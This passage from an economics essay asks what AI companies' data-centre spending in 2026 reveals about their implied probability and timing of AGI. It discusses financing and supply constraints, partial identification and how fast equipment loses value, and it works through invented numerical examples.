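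If hyperscalers' managers behave like those Viscusi and Chesson studied, and think AGI unlikely, both effects favour building. A new data centre will probably lose money without AGI, and hope makes a likely loss easier to accept when its probability is uncertain. Fear makes staying out harder to accept, because it carries a small chance of a much larger loss. Hope can change the decision. Without the 200 loss, a maxmin board with a range of 1% to 50% stays out. A board that also gives some weight to the best case, a result of 130, will build unless it puts more than 78% of the weight on the worst case.

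The survey answers in *Hopes and Fears* are weak evidence about hyperscalers' capital budgets, because the managers were answering hypothetical questions and were not paying for data centres. Lautenbacher (2021) studied German firms' real investment during the COVID-19 crisis and found no evidence that managers' uncertainty led them to wait and see. Firms did put off investment when their managers' expectations worsened. The study does not directly test Bewley's inertia, because it measured how uncertain managers were, not whether they had a single probability. But it suggests that managers can be very unsure about the future and still base their spending on their best guess.

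## How far do financing and supply limits decide the amount spent?

A company may know exactly how much it wants to build and still not manage it. Lenders and shareholders may refuse to put up the money, or suppliers may have no chips to sell. If I* is the amount a company wants to invest, F is the most it can fund and S is the most its suppliers can deliver, an outsider observes only

I = min(I*, F, S).

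Suppose two companies each spend 120 because neither can raise more. One wanted to spend 150 and the other 300. An outsider who knew they were short of money could conclude that each wanted to spend at least 120, but couldn't tell which was more optimistic about AI.

### The shadow cost of funds

Large companies seldom face a fixed limit on how much money they can raise, but each further dollar usually costs more. Lenders charge more as a company's debts grow, and buyers of new shares bid low because they suspect the company is selling when its shares are overpriced.

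A company with plenty of money invests until its last dollar earns only the user cost, r + δ. A company that is short of money stops earlier, while another dollar of equipment would still earn more than that. Economists call the difference the shadow cost of funds, written here as λ. Added to Wachter and Wachter's investment condition, it gives

(1/3) × (z/K)^(2/3) × Ω(p) = r + δ + λ.

A shadow cost (λ) of ten percentage points has the same effect as raising the required return from 15% to 25%, so it cuts the capital the company chooses by about 28%. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors supply as much money as the companies want at the required return, so λ is zero. If λ had risen to ten points since 2022, the implied jump in productivity would be 3.8 instead of 2.7. An analyst who overlooks a shortage of money will therefore underestimate the companies' optimism.

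Suppose the company in the running example has 100 in cash, which pays for the first data centre, but must raise outside money for the second. If outside money costs it 10% more than its own, the second data centre effectively costs 110. The company then breaks even on the second when 370p = 80, or p = 21.6%. The table shows what an outsider could infer if the company built only the first data centre.

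| Extra cost of outside money | Implied probability of AGI |
|---|---|
| None | 11.8% to 18.9% |
| 10% | 11.8% to 21.6% |
| 50% | 11.8% to 32.4% |
| 100% | 11.8% to 45.9% |
| No outside money at any price | 11.8% or more |

### Does investment that follows cash reveal a shortage?

Economists cannot observe λ, so they have looked for behaviour that would reveal it. In *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, Steven Fazzari, Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Petersen (1988) reasoned that a firm with easy access to money invests according to its opportunities, regardless of that year's cash flow, while a firm that is short of money will spend extra cash on projects it had put off.

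"Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment" (1988) studied 422 large American manufacturers from 1970 to 1984. It grouped them by dividend payout, on the theory that firms with low payouts keep their cash because outside money is expensive. To account for differences in investment opportunities, it controlled for Tobin's q, a firm's market value relative to the cost of replacing its assets. An extra dollar of cash flow was associated with about 46 cents of extra investment at the 49 firms that paid out least, compared with 23 cents at the firms that paid out most.

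For *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?* (1997), Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales read the annual reports of the same 49 firms. In about 85% of cases, counting each firm in each year as one case, they found no sign that the firm would have been unable to invest more. The link between cash and investment was strongest at the 19 firms that never seemed short of money, where each extra dollar of cash went with about 70 cents more investment. The figure was 34 cents at the 22 firms that had probably been short in at least one year.

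Kaplan and Zingales also explained why the link can run the wrong way. Let c be how fast the cost of outside money rises as a firm raises more of it, and b how fast the return on investment falls as the firm invests more. An extra dollar of cash then raises investment by

c/(c + b).

Suppose a firm pays the same ten-point premium on every dollar it raises from outside, so c is zero. If it receives more cash, it raises less outside money and invests as much as before, even though the premium has cut its capital by 28%. A firm whose premium is tiny but rises steeply will respond strongly to extra cash, even though it already invests nearly as much as it wants. The response to cash therefore depends on how steeply the cost of funds rises, but an outsider needs to know the level of that cost.

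Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen replied in 2000 that the 49 firms were too similar to sort reliably. They also argued that some firms in the constrained group were in financial distress, and that distressed firms use extra cash to satisfy creditors. This could explain the group's weak response, but it would not show that the original test is valid for other firms.

The test is also flawed for the hyperscalers because rising demand for cloud computing gives them both more cash and more reason to build, and their share prices may not fully reflect the change in their prospects. Sorting firms by dividends would put Amazon, which has historically paid none, among those most likely to be short of money. With only five companies to study, it makes more sense to read their accounts, as Kaplan and Zingales did for the firms in their sample.

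### The hyperscalers' money in 2026

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it pays for property and equipment. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft fell to $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209.1 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald.

| Company | Capex, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
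| Amazon | $78.7 billion | Negative |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow over the past year fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion. Part of Alphabet's shortfall came from paying a European Commission fine and buying inventory for the AI chip systems it sells to customers, not from building data centres.

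Profits are a poor guide to what a company can fund. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet earned $112 billion in the second quarter, but that 69% of it came from paper gains on its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic. Alphabet can't spend those gains on chips unless it sells the shares or borrows against them. Its free cash flow that quarter was −$5.9 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet’s AI capex problem grows* (2026).

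A company with negative free cash flow has spent more than its operations earned, but a lack of money may not have limited its spending. Meta's shortfall was less than 3% of its $82 billion in cash and securities, though it also had $81 billion in long-term debt, according to Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026). To tell whether financing limits these companies' spending, we need to know how easily they can raise more money.

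**Debt.** *Microsoft's $25 billion blowout bond puts it in AI winners' circle* (Smith, Mutua and Barbuscia, 2026) reports that hyperscalers and data-centre developers sold more than $313 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first ten months of 2026, almost three times the total for all of 2025. But the large hyperscalers sold no such bonds for nearly three months after Alphabet's $25 billion sale on August 6. Lenders had at times pulled back and demanded higher returns, according to *Microsoft eyes to raise at least $25 billion in first US bond* (Business Standard, 2026).

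Microsoft ended the lull on October 29 with a $25 billion bond offering that drew orders for as much as $115 billion. It pays 1.05 percentage points more than the US government on its 40-year bonds, while Alphabet's 40-year bonds trade at a premium of about 1.33 points. In Wachter and Wachter's formula, the 0.28-point gap between the two companies would change desired capital by about 1%, and removing Alphabet's whole premium would raise its desired capital by only about 5%. Both premiums are far below the ten-point shadow cost in the illustration. If debt is limiting Alphabet's spending, the reason must be a limit on how much it can borrow without losing its credit rating or its lenders' goodwill, and bond prices provide little information about that limit.

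**Equity.** In June, Alphabet announced share sales of $84.75 billion: $18 billion of ordinary shares, $16.75 billion of securities tied to preferred shares, $10 billion sold to Berkshire Hathaway, and $40 billion to be sold gradually from the third quarter (CNA, *Alphabet to raise $84.75 billion in upsized equity offering*). About $30 billion of the gradual sales will cover taxes on employees' share awards (ABC Money, *Alphabet Capital Raise Upsized to $84.75bn*, 2026). That still helps pay for data centres, because Alphabet would otherwise have paid the taxes from its operating cash.

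Alphabet sold the ordinary shares for about 7% less than their closing price on May 29. If the earlier price was right, the company gave up shares worth 107 for every 100 it raised. The first data centre would then effectively cost 107, and its break-even probability would rise from 11.8% to 13.8%. If the earlier price was too high, the sale cost existing shareholders less than 7 for every 100 raised, or nothing. Sundar Pichai said investors ordered more shares than Alphabet was selling, according to Mint's *Google's AI race gets costlier as Alphabet upsizes equity raise* (2026).

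Meta plans to raise up to $95 billion but can't use most of it yet. In October it launched about $35 billion of share offerings, including $22.5 billion through forward sales, in which a company agrees on terms now and delivers the shares later, according to The Tribune's *Meta targets up to USD 95 billion in capital offerings* (2026). Meta will start selling the other $60 billion only after a new class of non-voting shares begins trading in 2027. Its chip suppliers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom may buy up to $5 billion of the first offering, so some of the money could return to them as orders.

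The fall in share prices after the October results made selling shares only slightly more expensive. Alphabet lost almost 13%, Amazon and Meta lost 7% and 6%, and Microsoft rose about 4% in after-hours trading. A loss of 13%, or $500 billion, implies that Alphabet's value fell from about $3.8 trillion to $3.3 trillion. Selling $40 billion of shares would dilute existing owners by about 1.0% at the old price and 1.2% at the new one.

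Angry shareholders haven't always changed a company's plans, either. Meta's shares fell by as much as 14% in October 2025 after it announced higher spending (Singh, 2025, *Meta set to raise $25 bn in its biggest-ever bond sale*). Meta expected to spend up to $72 billion that year and now expects to spend about twice as much in 2026.

Little of this suggests that a shortage of money reduced the four companies' spending in 2026. But the companies may have limited their plans to what they expected to be able to finance. Amazon's chief executive told investors in October, "We can fund this plan," but a company that expects lenders to balk at $300 billion may draw up a plan for $220 billion. The smaller plan would then look easy to finance.

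Oracle is more likely to face a real shortage of financing. In the week of Microsoft's bond sale, it calmed investors by promising to increase its gross debt by only $10 billion through fiscal 2030. It doesn't expect positive free cash flow until the second half of fiscal 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Unveils $25 Billion Debt Spree To Fuel AI Dominance* (2026). A smaller company such as Anthropic, which a bad purchase could bankrupt, may run out of willing lenders even sooner.

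Partners' funding can also lower a company's capex without lowering total spending, as in Meta's part-owned data centres. BlackRock's funds, for example, own 80% of the $14 billion complex that Meta is developing in El Paso. A fall in capex at a company that makes many such deals may therefore show only that partners are paying a larger share.

### Microsoft as a contrast

Microsoft's operations brought in $58 billion in the third quarter, and it ended the quarter with $64.5 billion of cash and short-term investments, according to Business Today's *Microsoft raises $25 billion as AI investments accelerate* (2026). Its finance chief, Amy Hood, expects free cash flow to stay positive for the whole fiscal year and said Microsoft would raise money when terms were attractive. One fund manager told Bloomberg he saw no "true need" for it to borrow. The $25 billion bond sale increases its debt from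 $35.5 billion to $60.4 billion, against $470.5 billion of shareholders' equity, according to Mint's *Microsoft plans $25 billion through bond sale* (2026).

For Microsoft, then, λ is probably close to zero, and F is well above what it spends. Its spending should be the easiest of the five to interpret as a choice, although it also needs things other than money.

### When suppliers are the limit

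Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter, less than the $50 billion it had expected, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). Microsoft attributes the shortfall to the same late deliveries that led it to cut its guidance in October, and Hood expects spending to speed up in the first half of 2027 as the capacity arrives. The $5 billion cut doesn't show whether Microsoft lost confidence in AI, because spending would have fallen by the same amount whatever the company believed.

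Power and construction can hold up spending in the same way. Mint reported that electricity shortages and local opposition have obstructed several AI data-centre projects. We may be able to tell what a company lacks from how it uses what it has. A company with power and buildings but no chips will have empty data halls, while one that has chips but lacks power will store them or rent space from someone with a grid connection.

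In June, Pichai said that demand for Alphabet's AI was "meaningfully exceeding" its supply. As with Porat's similar remark in October, suppliers may have failed to deliver, or Alphabet may have ordered too little. Only the first would keep Alphabet's current spending below what it wants. Either way, ordinary demand is strong, which lowers the probability of AGI that the spending implies.

A shortage of components can also increase spending by raising prices. In April, Microsoft expected to spend $190 billion in 2026 and attributed about $25 billion of that to higher prices for memory and other components, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft сообщила о росте капзатрат до $190 млрд* (2026). At the old prices, the same equipment would have cost about $165 billion. An outsider who looked only at the total would have mistaken this 15% price increase for a plan to buy more equipment.

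But Microsoft's willingness to pay those prices is also evidence about its expectations. If equipment becomes permanently 15% more expensive, each machine must earn 15% more to justify owning it. In Wachter and Wachter's formula, a company would then want 19% fewer machines, and the total value of its equipment would fall by 7%. To want as many machines as before, it would have to believe that AI had become about 23% more productive. Unless Microsoft was unable to cancel its orders or expects prices to fall back, its purchases at the higher prices suggest more optimism than the same purchases at the old prices would have.

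### When money is too cheap

A company with more cash than good projects may build something mediocre because its managers prefer a larger company to a larger dividend. Suppose the managers in the running example value a dollar of spare cash at only 90 cents. They then treat the first data centre as costing 90 rather than 100, and build it if they think the probability of AGI is above 30/340, or 8.8%. An outsider who knew only the true cost would infer that they put the probability above 11.8%, when it could be as low as 8.8%.

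Spare cash could have explained much of the hyperscalers' spending in 2024. It is now a weaker explanation for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which are spending more cash than their operations bring in. Managers who sell new shares to build data centres are raising money for that purpose, not just finding a use for cash they already have.

High share prices can have a similar effect. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, models this by making the growth rate of the capital stock depend on Tobin's q:

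growth of capital = ψ × log q − δ.

ψ measures how strongly investment responds to the market value of existing capital. If ψ is 1 (a value chosen for illustration), a 10% rise in that market value raises the capital stock's annual growth rate by about 9.5 percentage points.

The economy in the model can settle at either a low or a high level of capital. AI equipment does work people used to do, so income shifts towards the owners of capital, who save more of it than workers do. Their savings lower interest rates, which makes a larger stock of equipment worth keeping. The high level sustains itself once the economy passes a threshold between the two, but investors who price capital correctly will not move the economy from the low level to the high one.

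Excessive optimism can. Investors believe that AI capital will earn an extra return, x, which it never actually earns. They bid up its price, companies build, and as the expected profits fail to appear, the investors slowly lose their optimism:

x after t years = (initial x)/(1 + h × t),

where h is how much weight they give to new evidence at the start. If x begins at five percentage points and h is 0.5, then x falls to 2.5 points after two years and to one point after eight.

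The boom succeeds only if capital builds up before investors lose too much confidence. Suppose the economy at first needs an x of at least three points to stay on the path to the high level, and that this requirement falls steadily to zero as capital approaches the threshold. Suppose also that after two years investors still believe in an x of 2.5. If the economy has covered half the distance by then, it needs only 1.5 points, and the boom continues. If it has covered only a tenth, it needs 2.7, and the boom collapses. A successful boom leaves wages higher than before, even after share prices fall. Caballero's figures are illustrative, so the model can't show whether the present boom is near such a threshold.

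Spending in this model still reflects the investors' beliefs, because they own the capital and there are no managers who might disagree with them. But a company's managers could take advantage of investors' optimism without sharing it. If investors pay 100 for shares that the managers think are worth 80, the data centre costs the existing owners only 80, and its break-even probability falls to 20/340, or 5.9%.

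However, the managers could also sell the shares and put the money in government bonds, which would benefit the existing owners without the risk of building anything. Overpriced shares therefore lower the threshold only if investors would pay less for a company that didn't build. Alphabet may be in that position, because it presented its offering to investors as a way to fund its AI strategy. This explanation fits poorly with the share prices of October 2026, when investors marked down three companies that were spending heavily. But investors may have been reacting mainly to disappointing revenue and profits, and shares can still be overpriced after a fall.

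### Telling the limits apart

The best clues come from what a company does when one of its limits loosens.

| Event | If the company is short of money | If it is short of supplies | If it is already spending what it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| It raises more money than expected | Spends more on equipment | Holds the cash or pays off debt | Holds the cash or returns it to shareholders |
| Suppliers offer extra capacity | Turns it down or finds a partner to pay | Buys it | Turns it down |
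| It has cash left for dividends and buybacks | Cuts them to fund equipment | Continues them | Continues them |

Alphabet's behaviour seems to fit the first row. It raised about $45 billion from its public offerings and Berkshire Hathaway in June, then lifted its capex guidance from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion in July. If Alphabet had been short of money, the new funds would explain the increase. But so would the 82% growth in cloud revenue that it reported at the same time. Alphabet may also have sold the shares because it had already decided to spend more.

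Meta will provide another test in 2027, when it can begin its $60 billion of share sales. If the company raises its spending plans soon after the money comes in, without new signs of demand, money was probably the limit. If the cash accumulates while its suppliers fall behind, equipment was the limit.

A change in belief would be easiest to recognise at a company with ample financing and supply. In July, Hood said that Microsoft could slow its server purchases if demand changed, and that it could also delay much of its construction, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Soars After Results* (2026). If Microsoft cut its server orders while it had ample cash and its suppliers were delivering on time, outsiders would have good reason to think it expected less from AI than before.

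## What range of AGI probabilities and dates fits the same spending?

A cut in Microsoft's server orders would show only which way the company's expectations had moved. To estimate how likely a company thinks AGI is, an analyst has to allow for uncertainty about what a dollar would be worth after AGI, what ordinary customers will pay for computing, how much of a threat rivals pose, and whether the company could have bought more than it did. The result is a range of probabilities whose width depends on how much the analyst assumes.

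### Partial identification

Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions rule out some values but leave more than one possible. Suppose, for example, that a researcher asks 100 executives whether they expect AGI by 2035. Sixty answer, and 30 of them say yes. If none of the other 40 expect AGI by then, the true share is 30%, and if all of them do, it is 70%. The researcher can report that range without knowing why some executives didn't answer. If she assumes that they resemble those who did, she can report 50% instead. Asking 10,000 executives would not narrow the range if 40% of them still didn't answer.

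Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, thinks the assumption behind the 50% is rarely credible outside ideal experiments. According to his Law of Decreasing Credibility, first published in 2003, the more an analyst assumes, the more precise her conclusion can be, but the less reason anyone has to believe it. He advises first working out what the data show under weak assumptions that most people would accept, then seeing how much each stronger assumption adds. He calls reporting exact figures that rest on fragile assumptions "incredible certitude". A single AGI probability inferred from total capex would be a good example.

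Working out a range is useful even when the range is wide, because it shows which unknown makes it wide and so what evidence would help most. The usual complaint about ranges is that they are too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran and two colleagues proposed a worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but Cochran later played it down because the possible errors were so large. Manski replies that when a range is wide, researchers should accept that they can't draw the conclusion they wanted.

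### Bounds from what firms choose

*Moment Inequalities and Their Application* (Pakes, Porter and colleagues, 2014) shows how to estimate a range of values from firms' decisions. The method assumes that a firm picks the option with the highest expected profit, given what it knows. Researchers don't have to specify what the firm knows or how competition between firms will turn out, but they need a measure of profit whose errors either average out or don't bias the comparison.

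Their example estimates what it costs a bank to install and run a cash machine. A bank with ten machines must have expected the tenth to earn at least its cost and an eleventh to earn less than its cost. The average earnings of the last machine across many banks give an upper limit on the average cost, and the average earnings that one more machine would have brought give a lower limit. For 291 banks in Massachusetts in 2002, the limits were about $24,500 and $26,400, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly $20,500 to $30,400.

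About one bank in 18 had no machines. Without a last machine to consider, we can't infer an upper limit on such a bank's costs. Leaving these banks out could make the estimate too low, because they may have no machines because their costs are high. Pakes and colleagues therefore added an assumption that banks' costs are spread symmetrically around the average. A hyperscaler that buys every chip it can get presents a similar problem, because it hasn't turned down any chips it could have bought.

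Pakes and colleagues also tried the stronger assumption that banks' unobserved costs were unrelated to the size of the market, the number of competitors and the number of branches. No single figure then satisfied all the conditions. The closest, about $20,300, was below the original range. A statistical test rejected the stronger assumptions, so this more precise answer was probably wrong.

They then tried a first-order condition, the kind of equation that Wachter and Wachter use for AI capital. It assumes that banks can buy fractions of a cash machine, and it leaves out cost differences that banks know about but the analyst doesn't. The resulting estimate was about $28,500, above the top of the range, though the confidence intervals overlap enough that the gap could be due to chance.

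An analyst can also go wrong by assuming that firms know too much. Suppose a firm expects to earn 50 from exporting, but the analyst's model predicts 150. If the firm doesn't export, the analyst will conclude that exporting has a fixed cost of more than 150, when it might be only 60. Dickstein and Morales (2018), in *What do Exporters Know?*, avoid this error by making only weak assumptions about firms' expectations. In a 2015 version of the paper that used data on Chilean exporters, they estimated fixed costs 65–85% smaller than those from methods that specify what firms know.

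Dickstein and Morales also used their approach to test which firms know more, and found that larger firms were better informed about foreign markets, even ones to which they had never exported. This gives some support to the idea that the hyperscalers know more about AI demand than outsiders do. But exporters forecast sales in markets that already exist, whereas no firm has past sales in an AGI economy to learn from.

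Neither method can be applied directly to AI spending to infer a belief in AGI. Both use actual profits in place of expected ones, which relies on firms' forecasting errors averaging out. Errors about the sales of 291 banks may average out, but errors about AGI will not, because it will arrive for all five hyperscalers or for none, and if one is too optimistic, the others probably are too.

### Limiting how far beliefs can stray

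Asset prices also reflect both investors' beliefs and how much they value a dollar in each state of the world. *Misspecified Recovery* points out that an analyst must make assumptions that restrict one or the other to identify the beliefs.

Chen, Hansen and Hansen (2020), in *Robust Identification of Investor Beliefs*, loosely restrict both. They combine a model of asset prices with the probabilities that historical data support, then let investors' beliefs differ from those probabilities up to a limit, using a statistical measure of the difference. The method gives the range of expectations that fit both the prices and the limit, and even sparse survey evidence can narrow that range. They illustrate the method with investors' beliefs about economic growth.

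An invented example shows how such a limit works. One common measure of the difference between a belief p and a benchmark b is relative entropy:

D = p × ln(p/b) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − b)].

D is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the benchmark probability of AGI within a data centre's life is 10%, and the analyst caps D at 0.044. The belief must then lie between about 2.4% and 20%. If spending separately implied that the belief was at least 6.3%, the range would narrow to 6.3–20%.

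Decades of data can supply the benchmark for economic growth, but AGI has no such record. An analyst would have to take the 10% from someone's forecast and decide how far a board's estimate might reasonably differ from it. Doubling the benchmark would move the whole range upwards even if the spending stayed the same.

### Bounds for the invented data centre

The running example needs no benchmark. The company builds the first data centre, which gains 300 with AGI and loses 40 without it. It turns down the second, which gains 300 or loses 70. As before, k is the worth of a dollar with AGI compared with a dollar without it. If the company chose freely, its two decisions imply that

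300k·p ≥ 40(1 − p) and 300k·p ≤ 70(1 − p),

so 0.133 ≤ k × p/(1 − p) ≤ 0.233.

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of AGI, so the two decisions limit k multiplied by the odds, not the probability itself. For the first data centre alone, the break-even probability falls from 21% to 6.3% as k rises from 0.5 to 2. The table shows the range for the company's probability as the analyst drops assumptions one at a time, with each row keeping the changes from the rows above it.

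| What the analyst allows | Range for the probability of AGI |
|---|---|
| k is 1, staying out costs nothing, and the company refused the second data centre by choice | 11.8% to 18.9% |
| k may be anything from 0.5 to 2 | 6.3% to 31.8% |
| A company that builds nothing may lose up to 200 to rivals if AGI arrives | 3.8% to 31.8% |
| The first data centre may be worth up to 90 without AGI | 1.0% to 31.8% |
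| The company may have lacked the money or chips for the second | 1.0% or more |
| The first data centre may be worth 100 without AGI | Anything from 0% to 100% |

The threat from rivals lowers only the bottom of the range, because the company has already met that threat by building once. The fifth row has no upper limit, because a project that a company builds gives only a lower one. An upper limit requires a project that the company could have funded and supplied but refused. Companies tend to announce the data centres they build but not those they reject, so outsiders can infer many lower limits and few upper ones.

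Amodei's refusal to buy $1 trillion of computing for 2027 is a rare public example of a rejected project. But he feared bankruptcy, and it is unclear whether anyone would have financed the purchase, so his refusal gives no usable upper limit on how likely he thinks AGI is.

Not every probability in the table's ranges is compatible with every value of k. In the second row, for example, a probability of 30% fits the two decisions only if k is below about 0.55. If we knew that a dollar would be worth at least as much after AGI as before, the top of that row's range would fall from 31.8% to 18.9%.

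Watching the company accept and refuse more projects would help much less. Even if hundreds of similar choices showed that k times the odds was exactly 0.18, the company's probability of AGI could still be anything from 8.3% (if k is 2) to 26.5% (if k is 0.5). The survey researcher met the same limit when she asked more executives.

### If the boom is still to come

The invented figures may exaggerate the problem, so the calculation below repeats the exercise with actual spending. Wachter and Wachter attribute the hyperscalers' 2.7-fold increase in capital to a jump in productivity that has already happened. The increase also fits their formula if the companies are preparing for a jump that has not happened yet. The calculation is an illustration and goes beyond their paper.

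Suppose that AI productivity has not changed since 2022, and that the companies have gone from ruling out a jump to giving it a probability of p each year. Write B for the size of the jump they expect. They will want 2.69 times as much capital as before if

[1 + p × (B^(2/3) − 1)]^1.5 = 2.69,

so p = 0.934/(B^(2/3) − 1).

For a tenfold jump, B^(2/3) is 4.64, so p is 0.934/3.64, or about 26% a year. The companies want the extra equipment in place beforehand because it will earn far more if the jump comes.

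| Expected jump in AI productivity | Yearly probability that fits the spending | Probability over four years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times | 100% | 100% |
| 5 times | 49% | 93% |
| 10 times | 26% | 69% |
| 60 times | 6.5% | 24% |
| 100 times | 4.5% | 17% |
| 1,000 times | 0.9% | 4% |

Every row implies the same amount of capital, so a company that is almost sure of a fivefold jump would own as many chips as one that sees a 4% chance of a thousandfold jump.

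To choose a row, an analyst would have to say how much AGI would raise the productivity of AI capital. One guide is Wachter and Wachter's valuation of Amodei's "country of geniuses" at $52 trillion a year, about 60 times the $870 billion that they estimate the AI sector produced before the boom. On that definition of AGI, the spending would fit a probability of 6.5% a year. A more modest definition would imply a higher probability, because a smaller payoff has to be more likely before it justifies the same investment.

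The assumption that no boom has yet occurred is extreme. Cloud revenue has grown quickly, and customers already pay OpenAI and Anthropic well over $100 billion a year. If part of the productivity increase has already happened, expectations of a future jump account for less of the spending.

| Rise in productivity so far | Yearly probability of a further tenfold jump | Yearly probability of a further hundredfold jump |
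|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 4.5% |
| 1.5 times | 13% | 2.3% |
| 2 times | 6.0% | 1.1% |
| 2.7 times | 0% | 0% |

The last row is Wachter and Wachter's own interpretation. The probability of a tenfold jump falls from 26% a year in the first row to zero in the last, and the capital data fit all four rows equally well. Measuring how much more the companies' equipment earns today than in 2022 would narrow the choice, if an analyst could separate a lasting improvement from high prices caused by a temporary shortage.

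The high probabilities in these tables must be temporary, like the two years at 50% in Wachter and Wachter's own scenarios. The companies' value in the model stays finite only if productivity grows more slowly on average than the required return of 15%, which means that

p × (B − 1) < 0.15.

The yearly probability must eventually fall below 1.7% for a tenfold jump and below about 0.15% for a hundredfold jump. If AGI could arrive only once, the high probabilities would automatically be temporary, since the chance of another jump would drop to zero once it arrived.

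### How soon must AGI arrive to justify a chip?

The example so far has assumed that the data centre is worth 400 whenever AGI arrives within its working life. But a chip that is nearly worn out when AGI arrives will gain little value from it. How fast an asset loses value therefore limits what we can infer from its purchase about when the buyer expects AGI.

Suppose a chip loses 25% of its earning power each year, investors require a 15% return, and the rental price of a given amount of computing stays constant. Each year's earnings are then worth 0.75/1.15, or 65%, as much today as those of the year before. The share of the chip's value that comes in its first five years is

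1 − (0.75/1.15)⁵ = 88%.

Earnings from 2041 onwards make up only 0.25% of the value of a chip that starts work in January 2027. Even if AGI arrived at the start of 2041 and raised rental prices tenfold, the chip would be worth only about 2% more today. A company that expects AGI in the 2040s has almost no reason to buy chips for it now.

The same calculation can give a latest date for AGI in the running example. The 400 is now the data centre's value if AGI arrives at once. If AGI arrives after n years, the data centre earns its ordinary income until then and is worth 60 + 340 × 0.652ⁿ. For buildings, which lose only 5% a year, the factor is 0.826 instead of 0.652. The table shows the break-even probability of AGI arriving at each date, assuming k equals 1 and rivals pose no threat.

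| Years until AGI | Break-even probability, chips | Break-even probability, buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 28% | 17% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 31% |
| 10 | Not worth buying | 79% |

If the outsider's figures were right, a company that filled the data centre with chips would have to expect a real chance of AGI within five years. How strongly this supports short timelines depends heavily on what the chips would be worth without AGI. If they would be worth 90 instead of 60, the latest date for AGI moves from five years to eight. At 100, there is no latest date, because the company doesn't need AGI to justify buying them.

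Accountants' estimates of equipment life do not establish how fast chips lose value. Wachter and Wachter note that several hyperscalers lengthened the official lives of their servers between 2022 and 2024, with Microsoft and Alphabet going from four years to six. Amazon also reached six years, but in February 2025 it went back to five for some equipment, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. Even if depreciation were 15% a year, 78% of the equipment's value would come in its first five years and only 1.5% after 14 years.

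Buildings and power supplies last longer. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that each gigawatt of a large AI campus costs about $11 billion for the facility, $2 billion for grid connections and similar power equipment, and $28 billion for chips, networking and storage. About a third of the money therefore buys assets that might still be useful in the 2040s. However, only 7% of a building's value comes after its first 14 years at a 15% required return, or 17% at an 8% required return.

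Assets that last long enough to benefit from a late AGI are also poor evidence of a belief in AGI, because they are the ones a company can most easily justify without it. A company can fill a building with ordinary cloud servers, and it may be able to sell contracted electricity that it doesn't need. Suppose a building costs 100 and would be worth 130 with AGI in the 2040s. If ordinary customers would make it worth 95 without AGI, the break-even probability is 5/35, or 14%. If they would make it worth 100, the break-even probability is zero.

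The mix of assets shows when a company expects to use its computing power. That might still offer a clue to when it expects AGI, but customers may want the computing power long before then. A company that expected AGI in 15 years might secure land and electricity now and buy the chips later, whereas one that expected it in two would want the chips immediately. Microsoft's latest quarterly capex, about three quarters of it on short-lived assets, resembles the second pattern, but a company with a queue of ordinary cloud customers would also buy chips immediately.

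### From a yearly probability to a date

Even if an analyst could establish that the companies see a 4.5% chance of a hundredfold jump next year, he would not know when they expect the jump. In the simple version of Wachter and Wachter's model, the companies can adjust their capital every year, so their spending today depends only on the probability for next year and is consistent with almost any belief about the years after that.

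| What happens to the yearly probability after the first year | When the total chance of a jump passes 50% |
|---|---|
| It stays at 4.5% | After about 15 years |
| It doubles every year | In the fourth year |
| It stays at 4.5% for three more years, then falls to 0.15% | After more than 300 years |

The three boards in the table would spend the same amount next year, even though one expects AGI around 2030, another expects it around 2041, and the third thinks that if AGI doesn't come soon, it probably won't come for centuries. In the first two rows, the jump can happen only once, because otherwise the companies' value would be infinite.

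An analyst could try to infer changes in the probability from each year's spending. With 25% depreciation, actual and forecast capex would raise the five companies' capital to 1.1 times its starting level by the end of 2024, then to 1.5, 2.3 and 3.5 times by the end of 2025, 2026 and 2027. If the companies expected any jump to be tenfold and always owned as much capital as they wanted, the implied chance of a jump in the next year would rise from 2% to 8%, then 20%, then 36%. The cumulative chance over the four years would be 54%, compared with 69% assuming a constant rate.

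These figures could look like growing conviction that AGI is near only because companies can't adjust their capital quickly. A board that decided in 2024 to triple its computing power would have had to wait for chips, buildings and electricity, so its spending would have climbed in much the same way even if its view of AGI had never changed. These delays also make it harder to infer from spending when a company expects AGI. A company that must order several years ahead has to consider the probability of AGI in each of those years, and a single year's budget combines them.

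## Can stated forecasts supply what spending leaves out?

An analyst can ask boards that spend the same amount when they expect AGI, since their spending alone doesn't show whether their forecasts differ. If a board states its probability, the analyst can also reverse the earlier calculations and use the company's spending to work out what it thinks a dollar will be worth after AGI, or how short of money it is. This works only if the board says what it believes, and executives who talk about AGI usually have a commercial interest in what they say.

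### Using the statement and the choice together

In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), Manski argued that economists should ask people for their probabilities instead of assuming them. Economists usually assume that people know the true odds, then infer their preferences from their choices. Manski found this assumption implausible because students trying to predict what a degree will earn them face the same gaps in the evidence as labour economists, who disagree about the answer. If students ignore their own ability when they forecast their earnings, but a researcher assumes they account for it, the researcher may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings. An analyst who assumed that Amazon's board shared Metaculus's AGI forecast could make the same kind of mistake.

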